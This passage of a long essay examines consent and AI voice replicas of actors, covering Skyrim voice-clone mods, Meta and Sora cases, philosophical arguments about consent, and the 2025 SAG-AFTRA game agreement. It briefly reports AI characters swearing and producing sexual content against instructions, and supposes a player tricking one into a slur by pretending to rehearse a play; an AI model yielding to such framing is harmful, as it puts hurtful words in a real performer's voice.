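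The opt-in rule had existed from the start, although some coverage made it sound new. OpenAI changed how strictly it enforced the rule. The Los Angeles Times, as summarised by mxdwn, was blunter than the joint statement and reported that the company and its users had largely ignored the rule since the launch. The awkward lesson for performers is that Cranston had to find the videos himself even though a rule already required consent.

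He also had advantages that most actors lack. Viewers recognised him, his union could contact OpenAI directly, and the big talent agencies were already criticising Sora. Crabtree-Ireland told NPR (2025) that rightsholders could not feasibly find every use of their material. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the decision to a shortage of computing power and a wish to focus on other products. The actors' objections do not seem to have been the reason.

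### The Skyrim modifications

The problem is older than talking chatbots. Players of *Skyrim*, a 2011 fantasy role-playing game, write and share modifications, or "mods", that change its characters and add dialogue. The actors had agreed to record a particular script for the game, but in 2023 some modders began feeding the recorded lines into voice-cloning services, mainly ElevenLabs, and using the resulting voice models in pornographic scenes. Kotaku's *The Skyrim Modding Community Has Its Own Deepfake Porn Controversy* counted dozens of such mods, almost all about female characters.

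A mod's author wrote each line for the cloned voice without a language model, so it was clear who had chosen the words. The lines were also fixed, so an actor could download the mod, hear exactly what her voice was saying and ask for that file to be taken down. A chatbot, by contrast, may say entirely different things in its next conversation.

The actors depended on other people to tell them that mods were using AI copies of their voices. PC Gamer's *Anger from voice actors as NSFW mods use AI deepfakes* covered a list of affected performers compiled by a modder who called himself Robbie. He and others contacted some of them directly, including Cindy Robinson, whose character Valerica was the subject of a sexual mod. The mod's author had written that he respected the voice actors and would remove the voices if they asked. He took the voiced version down, but blamed "the actions of the reddit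 community".

Nexus Mods, the main site for sharing these files, allowed AI-generated content but said it might remove a mod after a credible complaint from an affected creator or rightsholder. This left performers to find and report the mods themselves, and a search would not find them all because some mod authors left off the site's label for AI content. In April 2024, a contributor to *AI voice mods are unethical*, a thread on the site's forum, complained that actors had to keep searching mods for their own voices. Defenders of the mods replied that players had been splicing actors' original lines into explicit scenes for years without much outcry. They have a point about inconsistency, but voice cloning lets modders go beyond rearranging words the actor once agreed to say.

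ElevenLabs told Kotaku that its terms required permission from the voice's owner and that it could trace audio to the account that made it. Even so, in October 2023 the voice actor Allegra Clark found a clone of her voice in a sexually explicit scene and got no satisfactory response from the company, according to the OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used Without Consent in Sexually Explicit Content* (2023).

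### How often this happens

There is no reliable count of these cases. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents, but it draws on press reports, so it can show what journalists covered but not how many performers had the same experience. Its entry on Meta's unlicensed bots, *Meta's AI Chatbots Impersonate Celebrities and Generate Sexualized Content Without Consent* (2025), is largely several outlets' versions of the Reuters story. The way incidents are categorized can also make cases hard to find. The AI Incident Database, a similar public archive, files The Wall Street Journal's investigation under user-created companions and underage personas, so someone searching for wronged performers might miss Cena's case.

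Reporters and campaigners tested the subjects most likely to cause trouble and published the worst replies rather than a failure rate, so Meta may be right that few users have such conversations. But the attorneys general put Meta AI's monthly users at nearly a billion. If one in 100,000 of them drew one objectionable reply a month from a licensed voice, that would be about 10,000 replies a month. Nobody outside Meta knows the real share, or even how many people chose a celebrity voice.

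Fame also distorts the picture, as it did with Vader and Fishstick, because reporters tested the bots of stars their readers would know. Talking characters became more common in 2026, yet the complaints that reached the press that year were mostly about prerecorded fakes. In an interview with Lake (2026), *Morgan Freeman says AI should do ‘what we actually are dreaming of doing’*, Freeman spoke about deepfakes that had him saying things he never said. The French actor Denis Podalydès sued over dozens of YouTube videos that imitated his voice, according to OECD's *French Actor Denis Podalydès Sues Over AI-Generated Deepfake Voice on YouTube* (2026). He could show a judge the videos, but a private chat with a talking character usually leaves the performer without evidence.

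## Is the performer wronged when a character says the words?

Even a performer who has a recording of the character must explain why the words wrong her. If she never licensed a replica, her complaint is easy to state. If she licensed her voice for a fee and then heard the character say something vile, the company will reply that she agreed. Two arguments support her, one about what she agreed to and the other about whom the audience hears.

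### What the performer agreed to

The argument from consent has three premises:

1. A company needs a person's consent before it makes that person's voice say something.
2. Consent covers an act only under the description that the person agreed to.
3. Nobody described this line to the performer, because it did not exist yet.

If all three hold, the company made her voice say the line without her consent, and so wronged her.

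The second premise comes from medical ethics. Onora O'Neill, in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), argues that people consent to a description of an act, and that their consent does not extend to everything the description implies or the act causes. Her example is Alder Hey, a British hospital where some parents who had agreed to the removal of tissue objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. O'Neill thinks the parents were logically right, even though organs consist of tissue. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), she says that consent to a proposal likewise does not extend to its more specific aspects. So an actor who agrees to "a barista who chats with players" has not agreed to a remark about burning down a café, although a chatting barista might well make one.

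Consent does not require approval of every detail. A homeowner who hires someone to paint the kitchen blue has not approved each brushstroke, but the painter does not wrong him by making them. O'Neill accepts this, arguing that wholly specific consent is an illusion because descriptions can always be made longer. In *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill (2007) treat consent instead as a way of waiving particular rights within limits, and deny that more specific consent is always better. On that view, the performer cannot complain merely because nobody showed her the line. She has to show that it falls outside the range of speech she permitted.

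O'Neill also thinks consent should assure people that nobody is deceiving or coercing them, which requires information they can extend as far as they like and permission they can take back. For a voice actor, that could mean reading the character's instructions, talking to the character for an afternoon before release, and being able to end the arrangement. An actor who had all of this and still signed would have little reason to complain about an odd remark on cappuccino. But taking permission back can't undo what has already happened. O'Neill notes that a surgeon can't put her appendix back. Similarly, an operator that switches off a voice can't recall a clip that players have already shared.

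*Is respect for autonomy defensible?*, a reply to O'Neill, agrees that she has identified a serious problem but finds her solution inadequate. The performer's case gives some support to that criticism, since an actor can sign freely, with all the information she wants, and still care a great deal about what the character says.

### Risk and payment

An operator might say that the performer knew language models produce strange replies and accepted payment anyway, which is sometimes a good answer. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, argues that people can consent even to a deepfake that harms them, and that if they do, its maker does not wrong them.

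Accepting a risk doesn't mean accepting every way it can turn out. A boxer who breaks his nose in a fair fight has no complaint against his opponent, but he does if the opponent had plaster in his gloves, even though both injuries come from a punch to the face. He accepted only the known dangers of boxing as people normally conduct it. A performer likewise accepts the oddities that remain after the operator has taken reasonable care, but not the results of a missing filter or of a weakness that the operator found in testing and didn't disclose.

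So the date of an agreement matters. James Earl Jones gave his permission before ChatGPT came out, whereas the actors who recorded voices for Epic's characters in 2026 could have read about Vader's first morning. They knew much more about the risk, so Epic has a better claim that they accepted it.

A performer who accepts a fee has agreed to less than it may seem. A stunt performer's fee pays for the danger of the jump, but not for the danger of a frayed cable. Silence is even weaker evidence of consent. O'Neill warns that if failing to object counts as tacit consent, people end up consenting to everything they did not think to forbid. An actor whose contract doesn't mention gambling has not approved gambling jokes, and she may not have imagined them.

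### Whom the audience hears

The second argument can succeed even if the contract is generous:

1. Listeners recognise the performer in the character's voice.
2. What the voice says changes how they think of her, or forces her to respond.
3. People have a strong interest in whether others portray them as saying things they would refuse to say.
4. A company that portrays her in this way against her will therefore wrongs her.

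De Ruiter (2021) defends the third premise in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*. De Ruiter argues that the distinctive wrong of deepfakes is using recordings to portray people in ways they would be unwilling to be portrayed, because face and voice are so close to a person's identity. De Ruiter also considers whether the result deceives anyone and what its maker intended.

The second premise does not require anyone to be fooled. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) describe illocutionary harm, which people suffer when others illegitimately force them to say something they would rather not. They retell a legend, almost certainly untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson wants to accuse an opponent of having sex with pigs. An aide objects that nobody will believe it, and Johnson replies that he just wants to make the man deny it. An actor whose replica used a slur might likewise be asked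 to deny it in every interview for a year, by journalists who know she never said it.

Still, actors have always voiced villains, and audiences do hold it against them. *Playing a bad character but endorsing a good cause* (Tukachinsky, 2019) describes a study in which people watched an actor play either a hero or a villain, then saw the same actor in a public service announcement. Those who had seen the villain rated the actor's own personality less positively and had more negative thoughts about the announcement. So audiences do identify actors with their characters, but hardly anyone thinks a director wrongs an actor by casting him as a murderer. That actor read the part, knew how the story would judge the character, and could have turned it down. The performer behind a replica had no such choice about the line. The argument from identification therefore needs some help from the argument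 from consent. The words matter to her because of how audiences react, and she can blame someone for them because she had no say.

Vader also shows how much a role description can cover. When he threatens to destroy a player, he does what Jones was happy to have him do for decades. Most people would say the slur falls outside that role, however evil Vader is.

A character's owner has authority over the character, but not over the actor's voice. Disney decides what Vader believes, and if Jones had disliked a line, Disney could have hired someone else to read it, so an owner might say that the character's words are none of the actor's business. (Meta had the opposite problem when it had Kristen Bell's voice but no right to Princess Anna.) Kirkpatrick's distinction between depiction and simulation helps here. A cartoonist who draws a politician interprets the politician through the cartoonist's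 own skill, whereas a deepfake uses data from the person's face or voice to manufacture a new performance. A voice matcher seems to depict the actor, as the cartoonist does the politician. Disney uses only its own character when it recasts Vader, but it would also be using Jones if it used a replica of his voice.

The two arguments cover different cases. A good voice matcher could make listeners think of Jones as readily as a replica does, so he has some complaint about both on grounds of identification. Hardly anyone would connect a nasty remark with the little-known actor behind Fishstick, but the company still used the actor's voice to make it and needed permission to do so.

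### Does it help that listeners know?

Players talking to Vader knew that Jones was not in the game. Experiments on deepfakes suggest that such knowledge reduces a fake video's influence but does not remove it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, warned 75 people that a video was a deepfake, then showed them the video, in which a fictional official admitted to a bribe. A comparison group of 100 saw a version with noise covering the incriminating words. On a scale from -3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), the warned viewers averaged 0.87 and the comparison group -0.40. Of the 52 warned viewers who said they believed the video was fake, 28 still relied on its content to conclude that he was guilty.

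In a second experiment, a specific warning cut the average rating of a fake video from 2.14 to 0.62, still above the comparison group's -0.29. In a third experiment, a different video, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat, also had a lingering influence. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that, because the people and events were fictional, some participants may have treated the video as part of the story they had to judge.

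Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran a much larger experiment with 1,250 people in the UK. In the video, a fake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning again reduced the video's effect on judgements of guilt but did not remove it. This is less direct evidence about performers because participants judged the politician rather than the witness.

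Neither study tested a licensed character in a game. A confession, unlike a character's insult, is presented as fact, and nobody who heard Vader swear would conclude that Jones had sworn at a streamer. The performer worries that some of the unpleasantness will affect how people see her anyway. Tukachinsky's result makes that plausible, since most viewers know that actors follow scripts and the villain still affected how they saw the actor. An "AI" label is unlikely to prevent this completely when general knowledge of acting does not, and a shared clip may lose the label.

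Kirkpatrick thinks disclosure would not remove the wrong even if it worked perfectly, just as admitting to a forgery does not make it permissible. The comparison is convincing for an unlicensed copy. With a licensed replica, the company has permission to use the voice for some purposes, so the comparison applies only to lines that permission doesn't cover.

A performer may also be wronged regardless of what anyone thinks of them. *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated* (2026) distinguishes control over how others represent a person from control over the relationships that an interactive copy makes possible. In the sexual role-play with John Cena's voice, a user could think no worse of Cena and still have an encounter with "him" that Cena would never have agreed to.

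### Three lines from the barista

A player might get the barista character to say a slur by pretending to rehearse a play. Unless the actor agreed to slurs, she did not consent to the line. The player has plainly wronged her by choosing the word and using her voice to say it. Whether the operator also wronged her depends on what it did beforehand. If it failed to block a well-known trick, or had told her that filters would prevent this, it wronged her too. If it took every reasonable precaution, it seems fairer to say that the player wronged her using the operator's product. The operator would still owe her a prompt fix and some help getting any clip of the line taken down.

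Now suppose the barista tells one player to vote for the mayor. The actor has never endorsed anyone, but the election is already over, the player doesn't believe the endorsement, and her career doesn't suffer. If wrongs require harm, she has not been wronged. Kirkpatrick argues that they don't, using the example of a man who owes someone £50 and means to pay. Before he can, the creditor steals his chequebook, forges his signature on a cheque for exactly £50 and cashes it. The creditor gets only what he was owed, but he has still wronged the man by making a decision that was the man's to make. An endorsement is more like a cheque than a slur is, because it has value only if a particular person backs it.

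The comparison with forgery is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, when a barista character says he likes the mayor, the actor is not obviously endorsing the mayor, though the case becomes much stronger if the voice is famous or the character claims to be the performer. Second, if the language model produced the sentence unprompted, nobody forged anything. The incident is more like a faulty bank machine printing a cheque with a customer's signature. The bank has made a mistake, perhaps a careless one, but it would do something worse if it learned of the cheque and refused to cancel it.

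Finally, suppose the barista makes a joke about oat milk that the actor, hearing it later, wishes she had recorded herself. On a strict reading of the argument from consent, this line wrongs her as much as the slur does, since nobody described either one to her. That is hard to believe, which is a good reason to prefer the looser reading, on which she waived her objection to a range of speech that includes jokes like this one. De Ruiter's account also implies that the joke doesn't wrong her, because the actor wouldn't object to the portrayal.

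The same joke is harder to judge when the copy is unlicensed. Kirkpatrick imagines a deepfake that reproduces, frame by frame, a scene a pornographic actor really performed, and argues that it still wrongs the actor because he did not authorise this use of his face. That seems right for the barista too. Even if the performer would have consented, they did not, and someone else made the decision and probably took the fee.

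### Judging the replica as a whole

Since nobody can approve each line, it may be better to ask whether the company should have released the replica at all. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a test in 2024, the "Minimally Viable Permissibility Principle", which Tech Policy Press' *Digital twins demand a new social contract* takes as its starting point. It applies to "digital duplicates", partial copies of real people that can act without their direct control. Danaher and Nyholm hold that making and using one is permissible if:

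- the person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use;
- it has at least some positive value;
- the people dealing with it know what it is;
- someone takes appropriate steps against harm;
- the situation doesn't call for the real person.

They offer these as sufficient conditions, so a replica that fails one of them may still be acceptable.

Fortnite's Vader does well on most of the list. Players enjoyed him, Epic said openly how he worked, and nobody needed Jones there in person. The safeguards against harm were real but imperfect. Consent is the weakest point, because Danaher and Nyholm think the person should be able to try the duplicate before others do, withdraw at any time, and consent again if its form or use changes. Jones could do none of this because Epic introduced the voice model after his death.

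Danaher and Nyholm expect the condition about harm to be the hardest to meet, because digital copies spread so easily. For talking characters, the consent condition looks at least as hard to meet. Danaher and Nyholm concede that people may dispute what counts as a new use, and a character that talks about a different subject in every conversation constantly invites that dispute.

Tech Policy Press calls ethical discussion indispensable but not sufficient, and wants the conditions tied to enforceable legal rights. *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, including Nyholm, 2026) instead grounds its framework in harm and proportionality. Permission, transparency and authenticity are supporting values whose weight varies between fields such as medicine and entertainment. Putting harm first is a drawback for performers, because a false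 endorsement that hurts nobody may not count for much.

### Who may speak for the dead?

A dead performer can't try the replica, withdraw from it or complain about it. Philosophers disagree about whether the dead have interests at all. Danaher and Nyholm think it plausible that people keep some interest after death in how others use their likeness, and that it weakens with time. They advise getting consent before death. If that hasn't happened, they suggest a waiting period before anyone may make a duplicate, perhaps like the 70 years or so that copyright commonly lasts after an author's death. Kirkpatrick accepts "reviving" dead actors on screen if the makers have the relevant permissions, but doesn't discuss who can give them.

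In practice, companies ask the performer's family. The family's authority could rest on several grounds, and a good one is that relatives may know what the performer wanted. Jones's family relied on this when they described his feelings about Vader. On this ground, though, relatives can only report what they know. Jones's family could say that he wanted the character to continue, but they would partly be guessing about whether he would have enjoyed hearing it improvise.

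Relatives may also inherit the performer's commercial rights. They can then sign a licence and collect the fee, but it doesn't follow that their approval makes the words his own, just as inheriting a father's pen doesn't entitle a son to sign his father's name.

A third ground is the relatives' own grief. Making a family hear a dead father's voice use a slur would be cruel, so relatives have a strong claim to refuse. Their grief is a much weaker reason to let them consent on his behalf. *Promising for patients or deeply disturbing?* considers therapy in which a grieving patient meets a deepfake of someone who has died, and weighs the patient's benefit against the rights of the person depicted. In that therapy the mourner uses the replica, but a family that licenses a voice for a game character makes it available to millions of strangers, so the benefit to mourners does little to justify the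 license.

Other people sometimes have a claim too. *Digital dybbuks and virtual golems* applies Danaher and Nyholm's principle to replicas of Holocaust survivors, whose testimony belongs to collective as well as family memory. Star Wars fans have no comparable claim, though they may feel strongly about how Vader sounds.

The best case for the family's authority may come from O'Neill's idea that consent should remain open to withdrawal. While he was alive, Jones could have withdrawn his permission, at least morally, if the result had appalled him. After his death, someone has to hold that power for him, or his permission becomes harder to withdraw than when he gave it. Relatives are the natural choice because they usually know the performer best and care most. On this view they act as trustees, who can stop a use he would have hated but should not approve one merely because they like it.

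Relatives who earn money from the replica are not ideal trustees, and some performers have no close family or don't trust the family they have. A performer can reduce these problems by leaving instructions that name the subjects the character must avoid and the person who may switch it off. Even a short list would guide the family better than their memories of the performer.

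## What consent do the 2025 video game strike terms require?

A performer who wants limits on what her replica may say has to get them from a contract. For many actors in American video games, that contract builds on the agreement that ended the 2024–25 strike. The agreement requires a studio to tell an actor a fair amount about a replica before she signs, but it gives her no right to approve or refuse particular lines. If the replica will talk to players in real time, she can do very little about it after signing.

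### How the strike ended

According to the preamble to SAG-AFTRA's *Interim Interactive Media Agreement*, the union's previous contract with the game companies was due to expire in November 2022. The two sides extended it while they bargained, but a year of talks failed, and the union called a strike starting 26 July 2024. During the strike, the union offered the interim agreement to studios that would accept its AI terms, so the agreement is a good guide to what the union wanted.

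The unresolved issue was AI. Slator quotes a union message telling members that the union had met "determined employer resistance" to the protections it sought. Pay does not seem to have been the obstacle to a deal. The interim contract raised minimum rates by 7% and then by 7.64%, which compounds to 15.17%, and the deal that ended the strike began with the same 15.17% rise, followed by 3% in each of the next three Novembers.

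The companies and the union reached a tentative deal on 9 June 2025, and the union suspended the strike two days later, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. Members ratified the deal on 9 July by 95.04% to 4.96%, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI* (2025). The deal runs until 31 October 2028. TRT World lists nine companies that it covers, including Activision, Electronic Arts, Disney Character Voices and Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that the union had filed a charge against over Darth Vader.

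Both sides sounded satisfied with the terms. Michigan Public (2025) quoted a union statement about "guardrails" for performers' livelihoods and a statement from the companies' spokesperson, Audrey Cooling, about provisions requiring "transparency, consent and compensation" for replicas.

The full text, the 2022–2028 Memorandum of Agreement, came out some months later, and the law firms Frankfurt Kurnit and Davis+Gilbert have summarised it. The drafts of May 2025 are bargaining positions and differ from the final terms in places, but they contain fuller wording. SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025) prints the union's counteroffer next to comments giving its reasons for each clause. The companies replied on 9 May with their last offer.

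### Which voices the agreement covers

An actor gets the new protections only if the voice in the game fits one of the agreement's definitions. The most important definition for talking characters is the vocal digital replica. In the companies' last offer, which SAG-AFTRA published, this meant a replica that can generate new vocal performances in a specific performer's voice. It had to come mainly from work she did under the union's game contract, and the studio had to be using it in her place. The new performances also had to be "objectively identifiable" as her, "including in the role of a character". Davis+Gilbert describes the final definition in much the same way. A visual digital replica is the equivalent for face and body, but it covers only new scripted cinematic scenes, so it matters less for a character that improvises.

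The two sides argued for months over how to decide whose voice a replica is. In March 2025 the union, SAG-AFTRA, wanted to decide this from a company's ordinary business records, such as the actor's contract, as its animation agreement does. It told members that a "readily identifiable" test would depend on the employer's opinion. By May it had accepted "objectively identifiable" as a compromise. Davis+Gilbert expects producers and the union to disagree about that phrase because the final agreement doesn't clearly define it.

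How the test is read could matter a great deal to an actor as little known as the one behind Fishstick. Most of the union's members would not meet it if players had to be able to name the actor, but nearly all would if an expert could compare the generated voice with the actor's recordings. The word "objectively" and the mention of character roles both favour the second reading, though the companies could argue for the first.

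The union also tried to delete the words "in lieu of that Performer", but they stayed in the agreement. In bargaining, the companies had pointed out that studios have long created expressive characters without actors, and the union feared they would use the phrase to argue that a replica wasn't replacing anybody. A studio might argue the same about a talking barista, since no human could record millions of replies, but the argument would be weak. The agreement sets a minimum price for real-time generation, which would be pointless if such speech never counted as replacing a performer.

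Three versions of the barista show how the definitions work.

If the studio builds the character's voice from the actor's recording sessions for the game, the result is a vocal digital replica, which has the strongest consent terms and minimum pay. Sessions from older games count too. The companies originally wanted to protect only new performances, but SAG-AFTRA reported in May that they had agreed to cover work under the game contract whenever the actor recorded it. For an actor with twenty years in a popular series, most of the useful recordings may be old ones.

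If the studio never hired the actor and instead built the barista's voice from a podcast she presents, the agreement treats the voice as an independently created digital replica (ICDR), a separate category. The actor must have worked under some union contract in the past three years, and she must not be working on this game under the union's game contract. The studio still needs her signed consent and must describe the intended use, but there is no minimum fee for pre-generated dialogue, so she must bargain for her fee. The companies' draft also left her to bargain for health and pension contributions.

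The line between the podcast voice and the session voice could be hard to draw. In the May drafts, a replica counted as an ICDR if most of the material came from outside the game contract. Davis+Gilbert reports that under the final text even "de minimis" use of covered recordings takes a replica out of the ICDR category, and warns that nobody has defined the term. If the studio adds an hour of old game sessions to fifty hours of podcast, the actor probably gets the stronger terms. Davis+Gilbert says the final text also favours performers by applying the minimum fee for real-time generation to ICDRs, which the union's counteroffer had not requested.

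The consent requirement has a large exception for licensed copies. If the actor has already authorised another company to supply her replica, the studio can use it as an ICDR without asking her again. For example, if she put her podcast voice on a licensing platform and the studio gets it there, her protection depends on her deal with the platform. The union accepted this exception but warned members that if they approved an outside replica, studios could use it without being subject to the game contract. Studios also don't need consent to use ICDRs for satire, commentary and other uses that the First Amendment protects.

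Finally, suppose the barista's name is Juniper, the actor has voiced her for years, and the studio types "Juniper" into a general AI speech generator, which produces something very like the actor's voice. The result could be an ICDR if the studio had typed the actor's name, but with the character's name alone it appears to fall outside the agreement, even if every player recognises the voice. The actor's best argument would be that the generator was trained mainly on the actor's game sessions, which would make the result a vocal digital replica, but that would be difficult to show for a system trained on huge numbers of speakers.

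SAG-AFTRA had anticipated this problem in its interim contract, which required a studio to get an actor's consent before prompting with the name of a character "uniquely associated" with her. In May the union proposed a softer rule covering any AI-made voice that a company intentionally created to be identifiable as a specific performer. The companies' last offer left that rule out, and SAG-AFTRA thought they wanted to be free to prompt with their own intellectual property, whatever voice came out. A studio has some reason to want this, because it owns Juniper and may not want an actor to have a claim every time someone types the name. But its ownership covers the character, and in this example the prompt also produces the actor's voice.

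The companies agreed to obey whatever law applies to replicas that fit none of the definitions. This promise added nothing to what the law already required, but in making it, the companies acknowledged that the definitions had gaps.

### What the actor learns before signing

The consent must be in writing and easy to notice. The actor can give it in a separate document or in a passage of her employment contract that she signs or initials separately. The document must also contain the "reasonably specific description" mentioned earlier. California's law on replica contracts has the same standard, as *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members* (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, 2025) notes.

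Much of the description comes from a list that the union won in 2017, after an earlier strike in which one demand was that studios tell actors more about their jobs. The memorandum that SAG-AFTRA (2017) signed with the companies covers, among other things:

- the game's code name, and whether it comes from an existing film, book, game or other work;
- whether the actor is returning to a role she has played before;
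- the genre, chosen from four broad groups, such as "fighting/shooter" or "role playing game";
- whether the part requires profanity, sexual or violent content, or racial slurs;
- the length of the role.

Studios may give this information orally when they book an actor for ordinary work. For a replica, they must give it in writing and also state whether the replica will generate dialogue in real time.

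An actor can learn from the list what sort of job she is considering. But it was designed for someone about to perform a script, and it fits an improvising character badly. The studio has to disclose whether profanity is *required*. That is enough for a scripted role, because the actor won't have to swear if the script contains no swearing. An AI barista may swear even when instructed never to, as Vader did. A studio could truthfully answer that the role requires no profanity, and the actor could still hear her voice swearing.

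It is then unclear whether the studio has broken its promise, as with the earlier barista who swears despite gentle instructions. The word "required" helps the studio, which can say that it described what it intended. An actor can avoid the dispute by asking the studio to write that the character *will not* use slurs, which is a promise about the result.

The interim contract also required a studio to disclose whether the character's dialogue was religious, supported a political position or candidate, or disparaged a protected group. By May 2025 the union's own counteroffer no longer included these items, and the union told members that it had made several concessions about what studios must disclose to get consent. The endorsement of the mayor in the previous section shows the effect of this change. Under the interim contract, a studio planning a politically opinionated barista would have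 had to tell the actor so. Now it may have to tell her only that it is a casual game, that she is new to the role and that the role involves no swearing.

In the May chart, the union's general reason for wanting more detail was that game companies are secretive, and an actor who doesn't know what she is auditioning for can't choose or bargain well. The companies wanted to limit disclosure for ICDRs to what they knew at the time of consent, and to be able to make the information confidential. Games change a great deal during development, so a studio may not know the details when the actor consents, but that is also a reason to ask her again once it does.

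None of these terms gives the actor a say over particular lines. The May drafts give her no right to read generated dialogue, veto it or have it removed, and neither law firm describes such a right in the final agreement. She could not have vetoed lines generated in real time, but a veto over pre-generated dialogue would have been practical. The union seems to have used its bargaining power on other terms.

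The agreement sets only minimum terms, so an actor can refuse to sign unless the studio accepts extra limits, such as a ban on gambling and political content, or gives her the right to test the character before release. This works for an actor the studio badly wants. But the agreement lets a studio ask for consent in the employment contract, so a less famous actor may get the request along with the job offer and know that others will say yes.

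It is also unclear whether an actor must consent to the creation of a replica or only to its use. The interim contract treated the two separately. By the time of the audition or job offer, whichever came first, the studio had to notify the actor that it would create a replica. The companies' last offer, in May, required consent before a replica was used, but for its creation only paid the actor for time spent helping to make it. Davis+Gilbert says the final agreement requires consent before "creation and use". If the May wording survived, a studio could build a voice model from old sessions, keep it, and ask the actor only when it wanted to use it.

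The companies' last offer did not require consent for ordinary editing of recordings, or for using a replica to alter a performance if the result stays substantially as scripted, performed or recorded. The replica exemption would probably cover repairs like those to Geralt's Polish voice, but not adding a new joke.

### Why a live character can keep talking during a strike

During the strike, a studio that had an actor's replica could in principle have used it to generate the work the actor was refusing to do. The union called this "scabbing", and the agreement largely prevents it. An actor's consent to generate new material lapses automatically for games the union strikes. For games outside the strike, an actor may suspend her consent by writing to the employer.

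Under the companies' earlier proposal, actors would have had to repay part of the money they had received for the replica before they could suspend consent, which the union said might mean $6,000 or more per game. In the 9 May offer, the companies appear to have replaced this with a right to finish generating material they had already paid for.

Under another exception, a strike doesn't suspend an actor's consent for a replica that the studio has already built into a game for real-time generation. Slator reports that this also applies to ICDRs. So if the union struck the barista's game, the studio could not use her replica to generate fifty lines for a winter update, but the barista in the released game could keep producing thousands of new lines an hour.

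The union accepted this because, in SAG-AFTRA's words, turning the feature off "may be too difficult and too costly" for companies. A game's story may depend on a talking character, and switching her off could break something players had paid for. But making changes is not always so difficult. Epic changed Vader's responses within hours, and an operator that runs its own voice service could presumably give the barista a stock voice for a few months. An exemption only for games that could not do without the voice would have addressed the companies' main worry with less harm to strikers.

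The exemption also leaves open whether a studio can rewrite the barista's instructions during a strike, as it might regularly do at other times, for example to tell her about a new map. The new instructions would produce speech that the old ones could not, and a striking writer or actor might well call that new material. The studio would say that the replica was already in the game and only the text given to the language model had changed. The May wording supports the studio, since it exempts the replica the studio had already incorporated, whatever the character says.

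Outside a strike, actors have no general right to withdraw their consent to real-time generation. The union told members that this consent, once given, lasted "in perpetuity". Onora O'Neill's idea that people should be able to withdraw consent is thus largely missing from the part of the agreement where performers know least about what they are agreeing to.

### Consent after death and for later games

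An actor's consent continues after she dies unless she explicitly limited it when she gave it. If she never gave it, the studio must ask whoever holds her rights, and if nobody can find that person, it must ask the union. The union said in May that its film, television and animation agreements have the same terms.

Relatives have less power than the previous section suggested they should, because they can't withdraw consent the actor gave, although they can consent if she never did. An actor who wants her daughter to be able to switch off the barista after she dies must say so in the original document, which few people sign with their deaths in mind.

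The rule for ICDRs is also limited to performers who have worked under a union contract in the past three years, which excludes anyone who died more than three years ago. A studio that builds a voice from such an actor's films or podcasts owes his family nothing under this agreement. For James Earl Jones, who died in September 2024, the period ends in September 2027 at the latest, and earlier if his last union job came well before his death. Any later claim by his family would have to be based on the law or a private contract.

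If the studio wants to use the barista's replica in another game, it must also get separate consent, and it can't get that consent when it first hires the actor. Frankfurt Kurnit says this protects performers from pressure to grant broad rights before they have started work. An actor is in a much better position to refuse once she has the part, has seen how the studio works, and perhaps has a following among players.

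Franchises, meaning series of related games, are an exception. When a studio hires an actor for a game that it has specifically identified as part of a franchise, it may ask at that time for consent covering the other games. It must describe with reasonable specificity how it will use the replica across the franchise, and agree on pay for each game separately.

This exception may remove much of the rule's effect, because large studios make so many sequels. In May the union noted that the two sides still had no agreed definition of "franchise". Suppose the barista first appears in a gentle game about running a café, and the studio then plans a horror game set in the same town. If the two belong to one franchise, the actor could have consented to the second before anyone thought of it. The studio would still have had to describe the intended use, and a description written for a cosy sequel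 should not cover a horror game. Her best protection is therefore a narrow description.

If an actor has worked on a franchise, companies can use her replica in pre-production without her consent, for instance to speak placeholder lines while designers build a scene. Davis+Gilbert confirms that the final agreement kept this exception and says it doesn't cover material for public release. The May offer included one session fee for the actor. The union argued that companies should always ask her, partly because studios define "placeholder" loosely and could use these recordings to continue developing a game during a strike. Players never hear such lines, but the actor's colleagues do, and one of them could leak a recording.

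### A flat price for unlimited speech

Under the agreement, a studio pays an actor one session fee for every 300 lines of pre-generated dialogue it makes with her replica, with a line averaging about ten words. The rate comes from the 2017 memorandum, which set it for reusing 300 recorded lines elsewhere in a franchise. A studio that generates 600 lines for the barista therefore owes two session fees, no matter how many players hear them.

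The minimum payment for real-time generation is 7.5 times scale, the union's minimum session rate, and the studio owes nothing more even if the character keeps talking for years. For pre-generated dialogue, where one scale payment covers 300 lines, the same amount would pay for 2,250 lines. That is about 22,500 words, or roughly two and a half hours of speech at an ordinary pace.

A popular character would quickly pass that point. In the imaginary game described earlier, a million daily players each exchange 50 lines with its characters, so 45 players would use up 2,250 lines. At the price of pre-generated dialogue, the whole game would cost nearly 167,000 session fees a day. No studio would make the game on those terms, which is a fair argument for some kind of flat payment. The companies had also argued that real-time speech was difficult to track and pay for by amount.

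The union had wanted the flat payment to be made annually but gave up that demand. It also proposed that the clause expire with the agreement, arguing that nobody yet knew how real-time generation would affect performers' work. The companies' last offer did not include that expiry date.

SAG-AFTRA disliked one-off payments generally. The companies had proposed another, of six times scale, for an unlimited amount of pre-generated dialogue over three years, which a studio could renew at the same price. The union objected that a studio would offer it only when paying by the line would cost more, so actors could lose by it but not gain. The lettering of the clauses in the 9 May offer suggests that the companies then dropped the idea. This objection is weaker for real-time generation, because a studio that uses it has to pay the minimum even if the character hardly speaks. An actor with a small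 part, who would otherwise earn one session fee, may do well. A lead actor who normally records 40 sessions has much more to lose if unscripted talk replaces recorded scenes.

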